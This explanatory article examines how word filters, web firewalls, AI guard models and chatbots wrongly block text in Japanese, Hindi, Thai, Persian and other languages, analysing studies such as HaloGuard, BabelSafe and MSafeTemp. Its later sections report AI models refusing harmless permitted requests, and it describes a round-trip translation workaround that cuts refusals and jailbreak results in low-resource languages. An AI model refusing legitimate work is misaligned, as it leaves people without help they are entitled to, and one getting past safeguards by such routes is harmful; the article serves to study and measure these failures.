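Short words make such accidents likely. Suppose a list contains 1,000 banned two-character words, and a writer draws at random from 3,000 common characters. There are 9 million possible pairs, so each neighboring pair has about a 1 in 9,000 chance of being on the list. A post of 1,000 characters would then contain a banned string by accident about one time in ten. Real text isn't random, so the true rate could be much higher or lower, but a list that seems short can still cause many errors.

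The remedy is to split the text into words and compare only whole words. Software that does this, called a segmenter, divides the example into 24, 口 and 交换机, none of which is banned. Segmenters make mistakes, especially with new slang, names and ambiguous strings such as 研究生命起源 ("study the origin of life"), whose first three characters also spell "graduate student". A sensible compromise is to run the fast string search first, segment only the texts that match, and send the doubtful ones to a person. Korean needs similar treatment even though it puts spaces between words, because it attaches grammatical endings to nouns and a whole-word search would miss a banned word with an ending.

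### Web firewalls that match bytes

Web firewalls can make the same mistake at the level of bytes, across neighboring characters. Many firewalls use the Core Rule Set (CRS), a free set of rules from volunteers at OWASP, a software security foundation. Each rule that matches a request adds points, and a firewall with the recommended setting blocks the request at a total of 5, which a single serious match is enough to reach.

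A bug report at the Linux company Red Hat describes a case from 2022 in which a tester typed 会社 ("company") into a one-field form and the firewall blocked it as an attempt to insert a script into the page. The rule looked for the byte BC followed at some point by BE. In UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, 会 is E4 BC 9A and 社 is E7 A4 BE, so the rule matched from the middle byte of the first character to the last byte of the second. An earlier version of the rule set had allowed the word.

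Judging by the pattern in the log, the problem affected far more than one word. The mark ー, which lengthens vowels in words such as メール ("email"), ends in the byte BC, and the syllable ま, which appears in the polite verb ending ます, ends in BE. So メールします ("I'll email you") would also have matched.

The first fix exempted little more than the word 会社. The firewall then blocked 鹿沼市御成橋, a place name in the city of Kanuma, and Red Hat replaced the patch in February 2025. The new version, which AlmaLinux publishes because it builds on Red Hat's software, blocks only text that also matches a second, more specific pattern. According to its comments, the attack works only on web servers that send pages in a particular old encoding, and only one server program, probably misconfigured, was known to be vulnerable. The new rule is a big improvement, but it apparently still blocks some ordinary Japanese.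 サーバー/クライアントを設定します ("I'll set up the server/client") fits both patterns, because a slash follows ー and ま comes later.

A different conversion error produced the next two cases. *False Positive with Rule 942100 when matching text "大阪大"* (kkondo, October 2025) reported that the firewall had flagged the first three characters of Osaka University's name as SQL injection, an attack on a site's database. The log showed that the firewall had converted 大阪大 to the three characters '*' before testing it. This would happen if a program kept only the last two digits of each character's code point, because 大 is U+5927 and 阪 is U+962A, and 27 and 2A are the codes for an apostrophe and an asterisk.

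In Microsoft Q&A's *Understanding Discrepancy in WAF Detection*, a customer of Microsoft's firewall described an equally odd match: they had sent 積極性 ("initiative") and the firewall reported finding Mu'. The same shortening gives exactly that result, since the code points are U+7A4D, U+6975 and U+6027. It would turn 82 characters in the main block of Chinese characters into apostrophes, including the very common 大 ("big") and 性 ("nature").

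Part of this conversion was added to fix false positives. According to LevelBlue, firewalls used to misinterpret Portuguese text because they decoded UTF-8 one byte at a time, and a new function fixed this by first converting each character to its code point. That function is the first step in the rule that flagged 大阪大. The next step preserves Portuguese letters, which have small code points, but not most Japanese characters. The rule also caused problems for users of Cyrillic. In *SQLi id:942100, false positive on combination of two chars*, landergate (2017) asked why the two letters ор triggered it.

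kkondo suggested changing the order of the conversions. Jozef Sudolsky, who answered for the project, replied that this might open holes in the firewall and recommended an exception for the one site. His caution is understandable, because thousands of sites would receive the change at once. It also means that every site with Japanese visitors has to discover the problem separately.

### The Core Rule Set's strictness levels

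The Core Rule Set has four "paranoia levels", each adding rules to the one below. OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels* explains their purpose.

| Level | Meant for | Expected false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | Any website | Hardly any; the project asks users to report them |
| 2 | Sites with real user data, such as a shop | Some |
| 3 | Security on the level of online banking | Many |
| 4 | An organization's most valuable systems | A large number |

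The Japanese words above triggered rules at the default level, where such errors count as bugs. From level 2 up, the set also has rules that count quotation marks, brackets and other symbols common in SQL injection. For years these rules miscounted characters in other scripts. OWASP CRS's *CRS version 4.24.0 released* (2026) attributes false positives in Chinese, Japanese, Arabic, Korean and Hebrew to byte-by-byte matching, and announces a fix. The list of symbols included curly quotation marks, which take three bytes each, and the firewall treated each of those bytes as a symbol.

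These bytes are very common in ordinary Japanese. The syllable す and the full stop 。 each share a byte with a curly quotation mark. A polite sentence ending in です。 or ます。 therefore scored at least two, and six such sentences reached one rule's limit of 12. Microsoft, whose cloud firewall includes that rule, advises customers to disable it because it "triggers too many false positives".

At level 4, the rules target non-ASCII text itself. In *Again about russian letters in Modsecurity rules*, valeriy-l (2022) reports that a rule against characters "outside of very strict set" flagged Иванов Иван Иванович, an ordinary Russian name. valeriy-l tried to fix this by giving the firewall a table of Cyrillic letters, but the rule doesn't use the table. martinhsv, a maintainer of the firewall software, replied that the rule was probably wrong for the site and suggested lowering the level, removing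 the rule, or exempting particular fields.

The idea behind the rule is at least as old as *Web Application Defender's Cookbook* (Barnett and Grossman, 2012), which has a recipe titled "Blocking Non-ASCII Characters". Blocking these characters makes sense for a system that only receives order numbers and English commands. On a public form in Russia or Japan, it wrongly blocks nearly all names, and an attack written entirely in ASCII may still get past it.

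For such cases the project recommends exclusions, which switch off a rule without editing it. OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* warns that the next update would undo any direct edit. An exclusion can remove a whole category of rules or exempt just one field at one URL from one rule. A Japanese shop could exempt the fields for names, addresses and comments from the character rule and keep the rule for order numbers and passwords.

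According to the guide, another reason to fix false positives is that each one can copy the visitor's text, including passwords, into an error log. The log that valeriy-l posted contained the full name.

OWASP CRS recommends testing the stricter rules in a trial that blocks nothing before raising the level. Administrators can then see the false alarms and write exclusions before visitors are affected. This works well if the trial includes everyone who uses the site. A European shop with a few Japanese customers a month could finish its trial without receiving a Japanese address, and the first one to arrive afterwards would be blocked.

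Some text is blocked before these rules can check it. OWASP CRS's *CVE-2026-21876* (2026) describes a default rule that accepts parts of a form labelled as UTF-8 or a West European encoding and blocks those in Shift-JIS, EUC-JP and GB2312, older encodings for Japanese and Chinese. This is easier to defend, because a firewall can't check text it can't decode, and guessing the encoding can also cause errors. In *Bug ID 436924*, which the network company F5 recorded in 2013 and later fixed, Shift-JIS text set off attack signatures. Most current websites send UTF-8, so the rule mainly affects old systems, whose owners can add the encoding they need to the accepted list.

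## HaloGuard, an AI safety classifier that reacted to the script

Web firewalls blocked Japanese words because programmers had written patterns that happen to occur in Japanese. A guard model instead learns what to flag from labelled examples, and if almost every Chinese example is harmful, it can learn to treat Chinese itself as a sign of danger. This happened while Astroware was developing HaloGuard, a guard model that checks a user's request before it reaches a chatbot. The developers found the cause, changed the training data, and released the model in July 2026 in two sizes, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In tests, the smaller one still wrongly flagged about two thirds of harmless requests in Hindi.

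### How a guard model learns a shortcut

Developers usually build a guard model by taking a general language model that already processes many languages and training it further on requests labelled safe or unsafe. HaloGuard was built from a model in the Qwen3.5 family. For each request, the model assigns a probability to each label. The training software calculates a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce it. The penalty is about 0.01 when p is 0.99 and about 4.6 when p is 0.01. Training the smaller HaloGuard on about 1.2 million examples, three times each, took eight hours on two graphics processors.

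The penalty depends only on the label, so a model can get the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose the data contain 10,000 harmful and 10,000 harmless requests in English, and 5,000 harmful requests but no harmless ones in Chinese. The model has to learn something about what the English requests ask for to separate them, but it can classify every Chinese request correctly by answering "unsafe" whenever it detects a Chinese character. A rule like this, which works on the training data but fails elsewhere, is called a shortcut.

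Early tests showed that HaloGuard missed harmful requests far more often in translation than in English, so its developers added translations of harmful examples to the training data, but not of harmless ones. According to *HaloGuard 1.0*, the classifier then gave near-certain unsafe scores to harmless sentences in non-Latin scripts, such as the Chinese for "the weather is nice today". Raising the threshold would not have solved this, because a threshold high enough to pass these sentences would also have let most attacks through.

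The same developers later found a different shortcut in a model that judges a chatbot's answers instead of the user's requests. Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, report that nearly 98% of the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first word. The model could therefore do well by judging only the question. They tested it on 332 questions, each with one safe and one unsafe answer. The model flagged both answers in 45.8% of pairs, neither in 40.4%, and only the unsafe one in 13.9%. It never flagged only the safe one, which a model that used the answers, even badly, should have done at least a few times.

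### Harmless twins in 46 languages

The repair of the script shortcut had to make the script useless as a clue. The developers did this in five steps:

1. They wrote a policy with 2,940 narrow topics. For each harmful topic, it lists the legitimate uses that a classifier is most likely to confuse with it. For arson, these include fire investigation reports and education in fire science.
2. They had a language model write harmful requests, each with a harmless twin that keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary but has a legitimate purpose, such as a legal, historical or clinical question.
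3. They translated both twins into 46 languages. The instructions named the script to use and told the translating model to preserve the tone, so that slang stayed slang. Otherwise the tidy style of machine translation might have become a new shortcut.
4. They discarded bad translations.
5. They limited how many examples each language could contribute on each topic, and set target shares for harmful and harmless text.

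If 5,000 harmless Chinese requests are added to the 5,000 harmful ones in the example above, a model that flags all Chinese text is wrong on half of them and is heavily penalized. The developers likewise put disguises (encodings, odd spacing and lookalike characters) into both harmful and harmless examples, so that a disguise alone would not indicate an attack.

The fourth step dealt with errors that people would miss in a language they could not read. When the developers asked a model to translate harmful text, it sometimes refused in the target language, and one Swahili refusal entered the data as a harmless example. They then compared each translation with 16 typical refusals and dropped close matches. Another model checked whether translated harmful requests were still requests for the same thing. In an Amharic trial, this check rejected 29 of 30 translations that the developers had confirmed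 as accurate, so they switched it off for Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba.

Training needs both the safe and the unsafe twin of each example. While developing the later model, Lenin and colleagues relabelled 19,033 borderline answers as safe without adding matching unsafe ones. The false positive rate halved, but the share of harmful answers the model caught fell by 17 percentage points. The model had begun to treat whole topics as safe, the reverse of the original mistake.

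The developers describe the data in each language as having about one harmful example for each harmless one, but their breakdown of the finished data shows far more harmless than harmful text outside English. Harmful requests make up 45.4% of the English examples, 28.7% of those in Indic languages and 25.4% of those in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A model that still classified text by script alone would now be more likely to let Hindi through than English.

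Harmless translations also hurt the classifier's performance in English. When they made up 65.6% of the data, it began to miss more harmful English requests. The developers capped the translations, exempted English from the caps and reduced the share of harmless translations to 44.7%. Protecting the English results thus limited how many harmless examples the other languages received. The developers do not report how the caps affected the false positive rate in Hindi.

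### Results by language

The table gives the false positive and false negative rates of both released models.

| Group | Languages tested | 0.8B: wrongly flagged | 0.8B: missed | 4B: wrongly flagged | 4B: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 22.1% | 0.3% | 16.1% | 0.3% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | All three | 22.5% | 1.4% | 17.6% | 1.9% |
| Indic | Hindi | 68.5% | 5.8% | 60.7% | 9.3% |
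| Arabic-script | Arabic | 22.9% | 2.0% | 17.8% | 2.6% |
| European and Semitic | Ten European languages | 16.2% | 1.0% | 12.7% | 1.3% |
| Southeast Asian | Thai | 62.7% | 8.7% | 52.6% | 12.0% |
| Average | 17 languages | 23.9% | 1.9% | 19.2% | 2.5% |

*HaloGuard 1.0* reports results by language group without listing the languages tested. Its "Indic" group contains only Hindi, not all eight Indic languages in the training data, and its Southeast Asian group contains only Thai. Lenin and colleagues list these languages in a later report that uses the same groups. The published averages are consistent with that list. The 0.8B model's average false positive rate comes to the published 23.9% if each group is weighted by its share of the 17 languages in PolyGuardPrompts, a public test made largely from human-checked machine translations of an English collection. Weighting by the number of training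 languages gives about 35%. The "European and Semitic" row contains no Semitic language, since the test has no Hebrew and Arabic has its own row.

The developers present the table as an internal test, separate from PolyGuardPrompts, and find it reassuring that both tests give the same average F1 scores, 86.1% for the smaller model and 88.0% for the larger. The scores almost certainly match because the two tests are the same. The table therefore contains no error rates for Persian, Urdu, Bengali, Tamil, Vietnamese, Hebrew or any of the seven African languages in the training data. It also provides little evidence about Hindi typed in Latin letters, which is common online, because the developers told the translating model to use only Devanagari.

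### Which English figure to compare with

In their discussion, the developers compare false positive rates in other languages with a rate of 4.3% in English. The 4.3% comes from seven English tests, while the 22.1% in the table comes from the English part of PolyGuardPrompts. The larger model has four English rates: 2.4%, 3.5%, 4.7% and 16.1%. Only the 16.1% comes from the same test as the rates for other languages.

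The gap between English and other languages depends on which English baseline is used. With a baseline of 4.3%, the smaller model seems to flag harmless Chinese, Japanese and Korean requests about five times as often as English ones, Hindi requests 16 times as often and Thai requests 15 times as often. With a baseline of 22.1%, it flags Chinese, Japanese and Korean requests as often as English ones, European languages less often, Hindi about 3.1 times as often and Thai about 2.8 times as often.

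Against the like-for-like baseline, the repair looks more successful than the developers claim. They describe the fix for non-Latin scripts as "only partial", but the model now treats Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Arabic about the same as English, so a general bias against non-Latin scripts can't explain the remaining problem in Hindi and Thai.

The baseline also shows that PolyGuardPrompts is a hard test, since even in English more than one in five harmless requests would be flagged. Everyday Hindi requests are probably easier. If the rate of wrong flags for Hindi fell in the same proportion as the English rate does on the seven other tests, it would be about 13%, but this is only a guess. Mislabelled test items are unlikely to explain much of the English rate. The developers reviewed 1,420 errors on English tests and found that mislabelling accounted for only 3% of the wrong flags. They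 did not report a similar review for Hindi or Thai.

### Why Hindi and Thai remain

The developers attribute the remaining errors to thin coverage. They write that the Indic and Southeast Asian groups have the smallest shares of harmful examples, 28.7% and 30.1%, and lost the most harmful examples when models refused to translate them.

Their own figures contradict the first part. The shares are even smaller for Chinese, Japanese and Korean (25.4%), the European group (26.7%) and the Arabic-script group (27.7%), all of which have much lower false positive rates. The total amount of data does not explain the difference either, because the average Indic language has about 1.3% of the examples, the same as the average European one, and the average Southeast Asian language has 1.4%.

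A shortage of harmful Hindi examples should also make a model miss harmful requests, as HaloGuard did before the developers added any translations. But HaloGuard now misses only 5.8% of harmful requests in Hindi, while it wrongly flags 68.5% of harmless ones. The developers propose adding more and cleaner harmless Hindi examples close to the boundary, which fits these numbers better than their explanation does. Such examples already make up 55.4% of the Indic data, the highest share of any group, so cleaning them may matter more than adding more.

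The share of ordinary harmless requests, such as recipes or homework questions, matches the false positive rates slightly better. Among the translated languages, this share is lowest in the Indic group (15.9%) and highest in the European group (28.7%), which has the lowest false positive rate. But English has an even lower share (7.9%), and the Southeast Asian group has almost the same share as Chinese, Japanese and Korean but nearly three times the false positive rate.

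Lenin and colleagues trained a multilingual version of the later model on different data, about a million answers in 17 languages. It wrongly flagged 12.8% of harmless answers in Hindi and 10.0% in Thai, compared with 4.7% in English. It also missed 22.2% of harmful answers in Hindi and 12.0% in Thai, compared with 4.6% in English. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones for requests, because judging answers is a different task. But Hindi and Thai again had the worst results, even with new training data. Both models started from the same small Qwen model, and both sets of results come from PolyGuardPrompts. The Qwen model may be weaker in these two languages, or the test's Hindi and Thai versions may be unusually hard or badly translated. Running an unrelated guard model on the same requests, language by language, would help show which explanation is right.

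This comparison also suggests that a classifier that is weak in Hindi need not over-block. In Hindi, the request model's false positive rate is about twelve times its false negative rate, while the answer model's false positive rate is lower than its false negative rate. Developers can partly control which kind of error a weak classifier tends to make through its training data and threshold.

Making the model larger helped little on its own. Going from 0.8 to 4 billion parameters cut the false positive rate by 27% in English but only 11% in Hindi, so the ratio of the Hindi rate to the English rate rose from 3.1 to 3.8. The larger model also missed more harmful requests in Hindi and Thai than the smaller one.

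Routine updates are also unlikely to fix the problem. Outside contributors compete each week to get harmful requests past HaloGuard, and the developers retrain it on the successful ones. The rules allow disguised text but require the underlying language to be English, so the contest provides no harmless requests in Hindi for retraining.

### What an operator can change

Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-0.8B*, the page for the smaller model, warns about the error rates in Indic and Southeast Asian languages and advises operators to adjust the threshold. The model flags a request when it gives the "unsafe" label a probability of at least 0.65, whatever the category or language. Raising the threshold for Hindi might help if many harmless Hindi requests score just above 0.65, but not if they score close to 1, as the Chinese weather sentence once did.

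HaloGuard is more likely to wrongly flag longer texts. It reads them through a window of 1,200 tokens (words or pieces of words) that moves forward 256 tokens at a time, and it flags the whole text if any window looks unsafe. A text of 10,000 tokens takes 36 windows. If each window had a 1% chance of a wrong flag and the windows were independent, the whole text would have a 30% chance. The windows overlap, so the real figure would be lower, but it would still grow with length. Language models usually split Hindi into more tokens than the same text in English, so a long Hindi text takes more windows and has more chances of a wrong flag.

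The developers also suggest using the larger HaloGuard to recheck doubtful cases, but this would probably not help much for Hindi. If the operator blocked only requests that both models flag, the false positive rate on the same test would be between 29.2% and 60.7%. The upper limit is the larger model's own rate. The lower limit is the smallest possible overlap between the two models, which flag 68.5% and 60.7% of the same requests. The true figure is likely to be near the top of that range, because the models learned from the same data and probably make many of the same mistakes.

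### Other guard models on BabelSafe

A guard model that hardly ever flags anything will have a low false positive rate. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 11 existing guard models and two of their own, and reported each model's recall (the share of harmful requests it caught) and false positive rate (the share of harmless requests it wrongly flagged).

Their test covers 13 language settings, including Arabic, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, but not Hindi or Thai. They took rules from 17 AI laws, drafts and guidelines, and had AI models write requests directly in each language instead of translating them. The simple requests either break a rule fairly clearly or are harmless counterparts of ones that do. In the harder set, harmful requests look like routine professional work, while harmless ones mention forbidden practices for a legitimate reason, such as checking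 compliance.

| Guard model | Simple: caught | Simple: wrongly flagged | Harder: caught | Harder: wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 34% | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 40% | 5% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama-Guard-3-1B | 46% | 46% | 47% | 45% |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 67% | 22% | 21% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 94% | 27% | 72% | 0% |
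| BabelGuard-1.5B | 83% | 13% | 57% | 5% |
| BabelGuard-7B | 99% | 6% | 97% | 19% |

Judged by wrong flags alone, omni-moderation would look best, because it made none, but it also caught practically nothing. Subtracting the share of harmless requests wrongly flagged from the share of harmful requests caught gives a fairer first comparison. A model that flags at random scores about zero, as does Llama-Guard-3-1B, which flagged harmful and harmless requests equally often. On the harder requests, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B scores 4 points, PolyGuard-Qwen 19, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B 72 and BabelGuard-7B 78. To avoid favoring models that rarely flag anything, Zhao and colleagues highlight the lowest false positive rates only among models that catch at least half of the harmful requests.

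The 6-point difference between the two best models does not settle which is better. BabelGuard-7B catches more of the harder harmful requests but wrongly flags 19% of the harmless ones, while gpt-oss-safeguard-20B flags almost none of them. Since harmless requests usually far outnumber attacks, many operators would do better with gpt-oss-safeguard-20B.

The test is hard on older guard models because its rules include duties from AI regulation, such as labelling AI-made content, that general guard models aren't designed to enforce. Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B has an F1 of 85% on requests in PolyGuardPrompts but 8% on the harder BabelSafe set, so its low recall probably reflects a different definition of harm more than poor language skills. BabelGuard-7B and gpt-oss-safeguard-20B received the relevant rule with each request, and the BabelGuard models had trained on requests based on the same rules. Human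 annotators agreed with the test's labels only 81.6% of the time, so gaps of a few points mean little.

Zhao and colleagues report scores for individual languages only for BabelGuard-7B, and only as F1. On the harder requests, these range from 88% in French to 93% in Portuguese, with Arabic and Chinese at 90%. A failure like HaloGuard's in Hindi, where F1 fell to 66.2%, would have shown up in these scores. The paper gives no such breakdown for the 11 existing models, so PolyGuard-Qwen's wrong flags, at 22%, could be spread evenly across languages or fall mostly on one.

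Speed also limits the choice. On the same hardware, gpt-oss-safeguard-20B took an average of 13.3 seconds per item, BabelGuard-7B 1.5 seconds and BabelGuard-1.5B about a twentieth of a second. Few chatbot operators would add 13 seconds to every reply, but they could run a small guard model on everything and send only the flagged requests to the slow one. If the slow model handled Hindi well, which BabelSafe did not test, most of the Hindi requests that HaloGuard wrongly blocks would be delayed instead. Hindi speakers would still wait about three times as often as English speakers.

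## Harmless requests refused by AI models, by language

Chatbots also refuse harmless requests when no guard model is in use. Comparing refusal rates across languages requires requests with the same meaning in each one. Several groups tried this in 2026 and found that English did not always have the lowest refusal rate.

### Pairs of prompts that differ in a few words

The cleanest test uses pairs of similarly worded prompts, one harmful and one harmless, much like the pairs in HaloGuard's training data. For example, "How do I persuade a confused old man to give me his bank card?" is a request for help with a theft, while "How do I persuade my toddler to give me the car keys?" is an ordinary question from a parent. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the form of the question, and a model that answers both fails to block the harmful request.

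Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, applied this idea at ETH Zurich to build MSafeTemp, a collection of prompts in up to 60 languages. They automated nearly all of the work:

1. A language model finds the few words that make an English prompt harmful and replaces them with labelled gaps.
2. The model translates the template. With the harmful words gone, it has less reason to refuse the job.
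3. It fills the gaps directly in the new language, with harmful words for one version and harmless words for the other. Some harmful versions use local groups, events or institutions.
4. A second model judges whether each result is fluent and whether it is really harmful or harmless.

Harmless versions of harmful requests are hard to produce. The judge accepted only 61% of those based on prompts from HarmBench, a public collection of such requests, and about three quarters of the rejected ones were still unsafe. Neuwinger and colleagues measured over-refusal only on requests that a model can safely answer in full. They set aside requests that have a legitimate purpose but whose full answer would reveal dangerous details, because refusing these isn't clearly wrong, even though a careful partial answer is best.

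### Over-refusal by model in MSafeTemp

The collection has two parts. One, from HarmBench, contains short, direct requests in 60 languages. The other, from WildGuardMix, is in 44 languages, and most of its prompts use role-play or other tactics to get a model to break its rules. The table gives the share of translated harmful requests that each model answered and the share of harmless ones that it refused.

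| Model | Direct: harmful answered | Direct: harmless refused | Role-play: harmful answered | Role-play: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 31.8% | 0.5% | 45.1% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 1.9% | 25.1% | 2.8% | 29.6% |
| Apertus-8B (2025) | 10.1% | 10.2% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5.3% | 7.7% | 5.6% | 12.8% |
| Apertus-70B (2025) | 13.0% | 5.3% | 14.2% | 7.5% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 13.7% | 4.6% | 10.7% | 6.1% |
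| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 3.5% | 0.3% | 17.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.2% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 7.5% |

Every model refused more harmless requests in the role-play part than among the direct requests. Some of the harmless role-play requests still include an instruction to ignore all ethical rules, even though the question itself is innocent. Few people write like that without a reason, so the direct requests are probably a better guide to everyday use.

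On direct requests, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B answered the same tiny share of harmful ones, but GPT-OSS-20B refused nine times as many harmless ones, with no measurable gain in safety. The newer version of Apertus-8B answered far fewer harmful requests than the older one but refused more than twice as many harmless ones, which is the more familiar trade-off.

The highest and lowest rates may both be biased. GPT-OSS-20B comes from the same family as the model that judged the answers, and Neuwinger and colleagues acknowledge that this may have affected its scores. Gemma-4-31B wrote the harmless prompts, and a model may be less likely to refuse text it wrote. The rates are also averages over up to 60 languages, so Gemma could refuse most harmless requests in one language and still average 3.2%.

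A bigger problem is that some of the prompts labeled harmless may not be. Neuwinger and colleagues collected 600 judgments on a sample of the prompts from safety experts who between them speak 11 of the languages. The experts found the prompts natural and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels, but with only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They often still considered a softened or fictional version harmful.

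If 35 in every 100 "harmless" prompts are doubtful, nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's 32 refusals per 100 direct requests could be defensible. If all 32 refusals were instead for the other 65 prompts, its true over-refusal rate would be 49%. The true rate is presumably somewhere in between, but the sample is too small to show where. Comparisons between models are safer because every model received the same prompts, but they partly measure how strict each model is about doubtful requests.

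### Training on harmful and harmless versions

Neuwinger and colleagues also trained four small models on MSafeTemp in two stages. The models first learned from examples of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, mixed with general instructions. The second stage was direct preference optimization, in which each model produced several answers and learned to prefer the better ones. The table shows the results on direct requests.

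| Model | Harmful answered: before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Harmless refused: before | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B (2025) | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |

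After both stages, all four models answered fewer harmful requests. Both Apertus models also refused fewer harmless requests, while Llama refused about as many as before and Olmo refused seven times as many. Results for languages missing from the training data improved almost as much as results for those in it, which is promising for languages that are unlikely to get training data.

The same process produced the training data and this test, though, so the models may partly have learned its style. Results were more mixed on OR-Bench, a separate English collection of prompts meant to be harmless. Apertus-8B's refusals fell from 82.6% to 34.6%, Olmo's barely changed, and Llama's rose from 4.6% to 24.8%. Some of Llama's new refusals may be right, because the judging model considered about 20% of the OR-Bench prompts harmful. All four models also scored between 7 and 16 percentage points lower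 on a test of school mathematics, which would affect users in every language.

### Rewriting hate speech politely

A harmless request can also contain harmful text. Moderators, for example, may want a model to rewrite an abusive post politely while keeping its point. Im, Yuan and Färber (2026), in *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models*, gave nine models this task with posts from three English collections. Since the instruction is always legitimate, every refusal is an error. They also counted answers that rewrote the post but added a moral lecture as refusals, so their refusal rates include some cases where the user got a usable result.

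In English, refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the collection. The share of posts about nationality was 1.63 times as high among the refusals as in the collections, and the share of posts about religion was 1.49 times as high. Swear words were less strongly associated with refusal.

Im and colleagues then tested five of the models in French, Spanish, German, Chinese and Korean. The models refused less often in most of these languages than in English. Refusal rates were highest in Spanish, above 40% for Gemma 2 9B, and lowest in Chinese, down to 0.44% for GPT-4o mini.

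This counts against the idea that over-refusal is always worse outside English, but it doesn't show that Chinese speakers are better served. Im and colleagues suspect that the models miss abuse in Chinese. The posts also came from a different source for each language, and refusal rates can vary widely by source. Within English alone, Mixtral refused 3.7% of posts from one collection and 32.5% from another. If the Spanish posts mention nationalities or religions more often than the Chinese ones, even a model that treated both languages alike would refuse more of the Spanish posts.

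Im and colleagues also tried a workaround for English posts. A translation model turned each post into Chinese, GPT-4o mini rewrote it in Chinese, and the translation model turned the result back into English. On one English collection, refusals fell from 11.78% to 1.09%. The final texts overlapped only moderately in meaning with the originals, scoring 0.35 on a scale where unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones score 1. Rewriting is meant to change the posts somewhat, and without a score for rewriting done directly in English, it is hard to tell how much meaning the workaround loses. If the models are just worse at detecting unsafe content in Chinese, the workaround avoids wrong refusals by weakening the safeguard as a whole. Im and colleagues advise caution because the workaround may affect the detection of unsafe content.

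### Guardrails for asylum seekers' questions in Persian

*Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails* (Pakzad and Nissani, 2026), a study for Mozilla's AI company, Mozilla.ai, tested how consistently guardrails work in Persian. A guardrail here is an AI model that checks a chatbot's answers against a written policy. Pakzad and Nissani wrote 30 questions that asylum seekers or the officials who interview them might ask, and had a person check the Persian translations. Three chatbots (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Mistral Small) answered each question in English and Persian, giving 180 answers. Three guardrails then scored every answer twice, once with the policy in English and once in Persian. One of the researchers, who is fluent in Persian, also scored the answers by hand for comparison.

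The guardrail Glider's score changed by at least two points on a five-point scale for 78 of the 180 answers when the policy was in a different language, although the language should make no difference. GPT-5-nano, which only passed or failed an answer, gave a different result for an average of 27. The third guardrail, FlowJudge, changed its score by at least two points for only three answers, probably because it gave nearly everything a high score.

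The errors affected Persian speakers in different ways. Glider was too strict by about 1.3 points on average in both languages. FlowJudge was too generous, by about 0.8 points for Persian answers and 0.4 for English ones, so it would let more poor advice through in Persian. The human rater failed 7 of the 180 answers, while GPT-5-nano failed 29 with the English policy, so at least 22 of GPT-5-nano's fail verdicts were wrong by the rater's standard. Of the 29 answers it failed, 18 were in English.

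A user asked in Persian about challenging a new Croatian rule that required asylum seekers to unlock their phones, and mentioned thinking of buying a new phone. GPT-5-nano, acting as a guardrail, wrongly failed Gemini's answer as guidance on evading the police, although the rater had passed all of Gemini's Persian answers. Pakzad and Nissani noticed that GPT-5-nano sometimes confused the user's question with the chatbot's answer, especially in Persian. In a service that withholds failed answers, the user would have received no advice about the law.

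The exact figures could easily shift, because the study used one rater and 30 questions, and ran two of the guardrails only once. But Glider's inconsistency is too large for a few unlucky questions to explain. A charity that translated its policy into Persian to serve Persian speakers better could unknowingly change which answers those speakers receive.

### The "Dual Curse"

Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, argue that in low-resource languages, those with little text for training AI, a model gives harmful answers that it would withhold in English and also refuses harmless questions that it would answer in English. For example, they write that a model will produce ethnic slurs in Javanese but refuse a Javanese student who asks about the mass killings in Indonesia in 1965–66.

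Lucas and colleagues take their main figures from *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024). Shen, Tan and colleagues translated malicious requests into many languages and sent them to GPT-4. GPT-4 gave harmful answers about 1% of the time in languages such as French and Chinese, and 35% of the time in low-resource languages, though the nine low-resource languages in their results table average 30%. This is good evidence that protection is weaker in low-resource languages, at least in a model that is now old.

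The evidence for more refusals is much weaker. Lucas and colleagues cite a fall in GPT-4's "following rate" from nearly 100% to about 80%. But Shen and colleagues, who measured that rate, counted a refusal as following the request because it shows that the model understood. The rate fell because of nonsensical or irrelevant answers. GPT-4 refused every malicious request in French but only about 52 of every 100 in Hausa, where about 24 got a harmful answer and 24 an irrelevant one. The test included no harmless requests, so it could not measure wrongful refusals.

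The Javanese example has the same weakness. Lucas and colleagues cite Shen and colleagues for both the student's question and a claim about GPT-5, but Shen and colleagues' experiment used only malicious requests and predated GPT-5. Lucas and colleagues do say that the key figures need independent replication. Irrelevant answers, like refusals, leave the user without help, but better safety calibration won't fix them.

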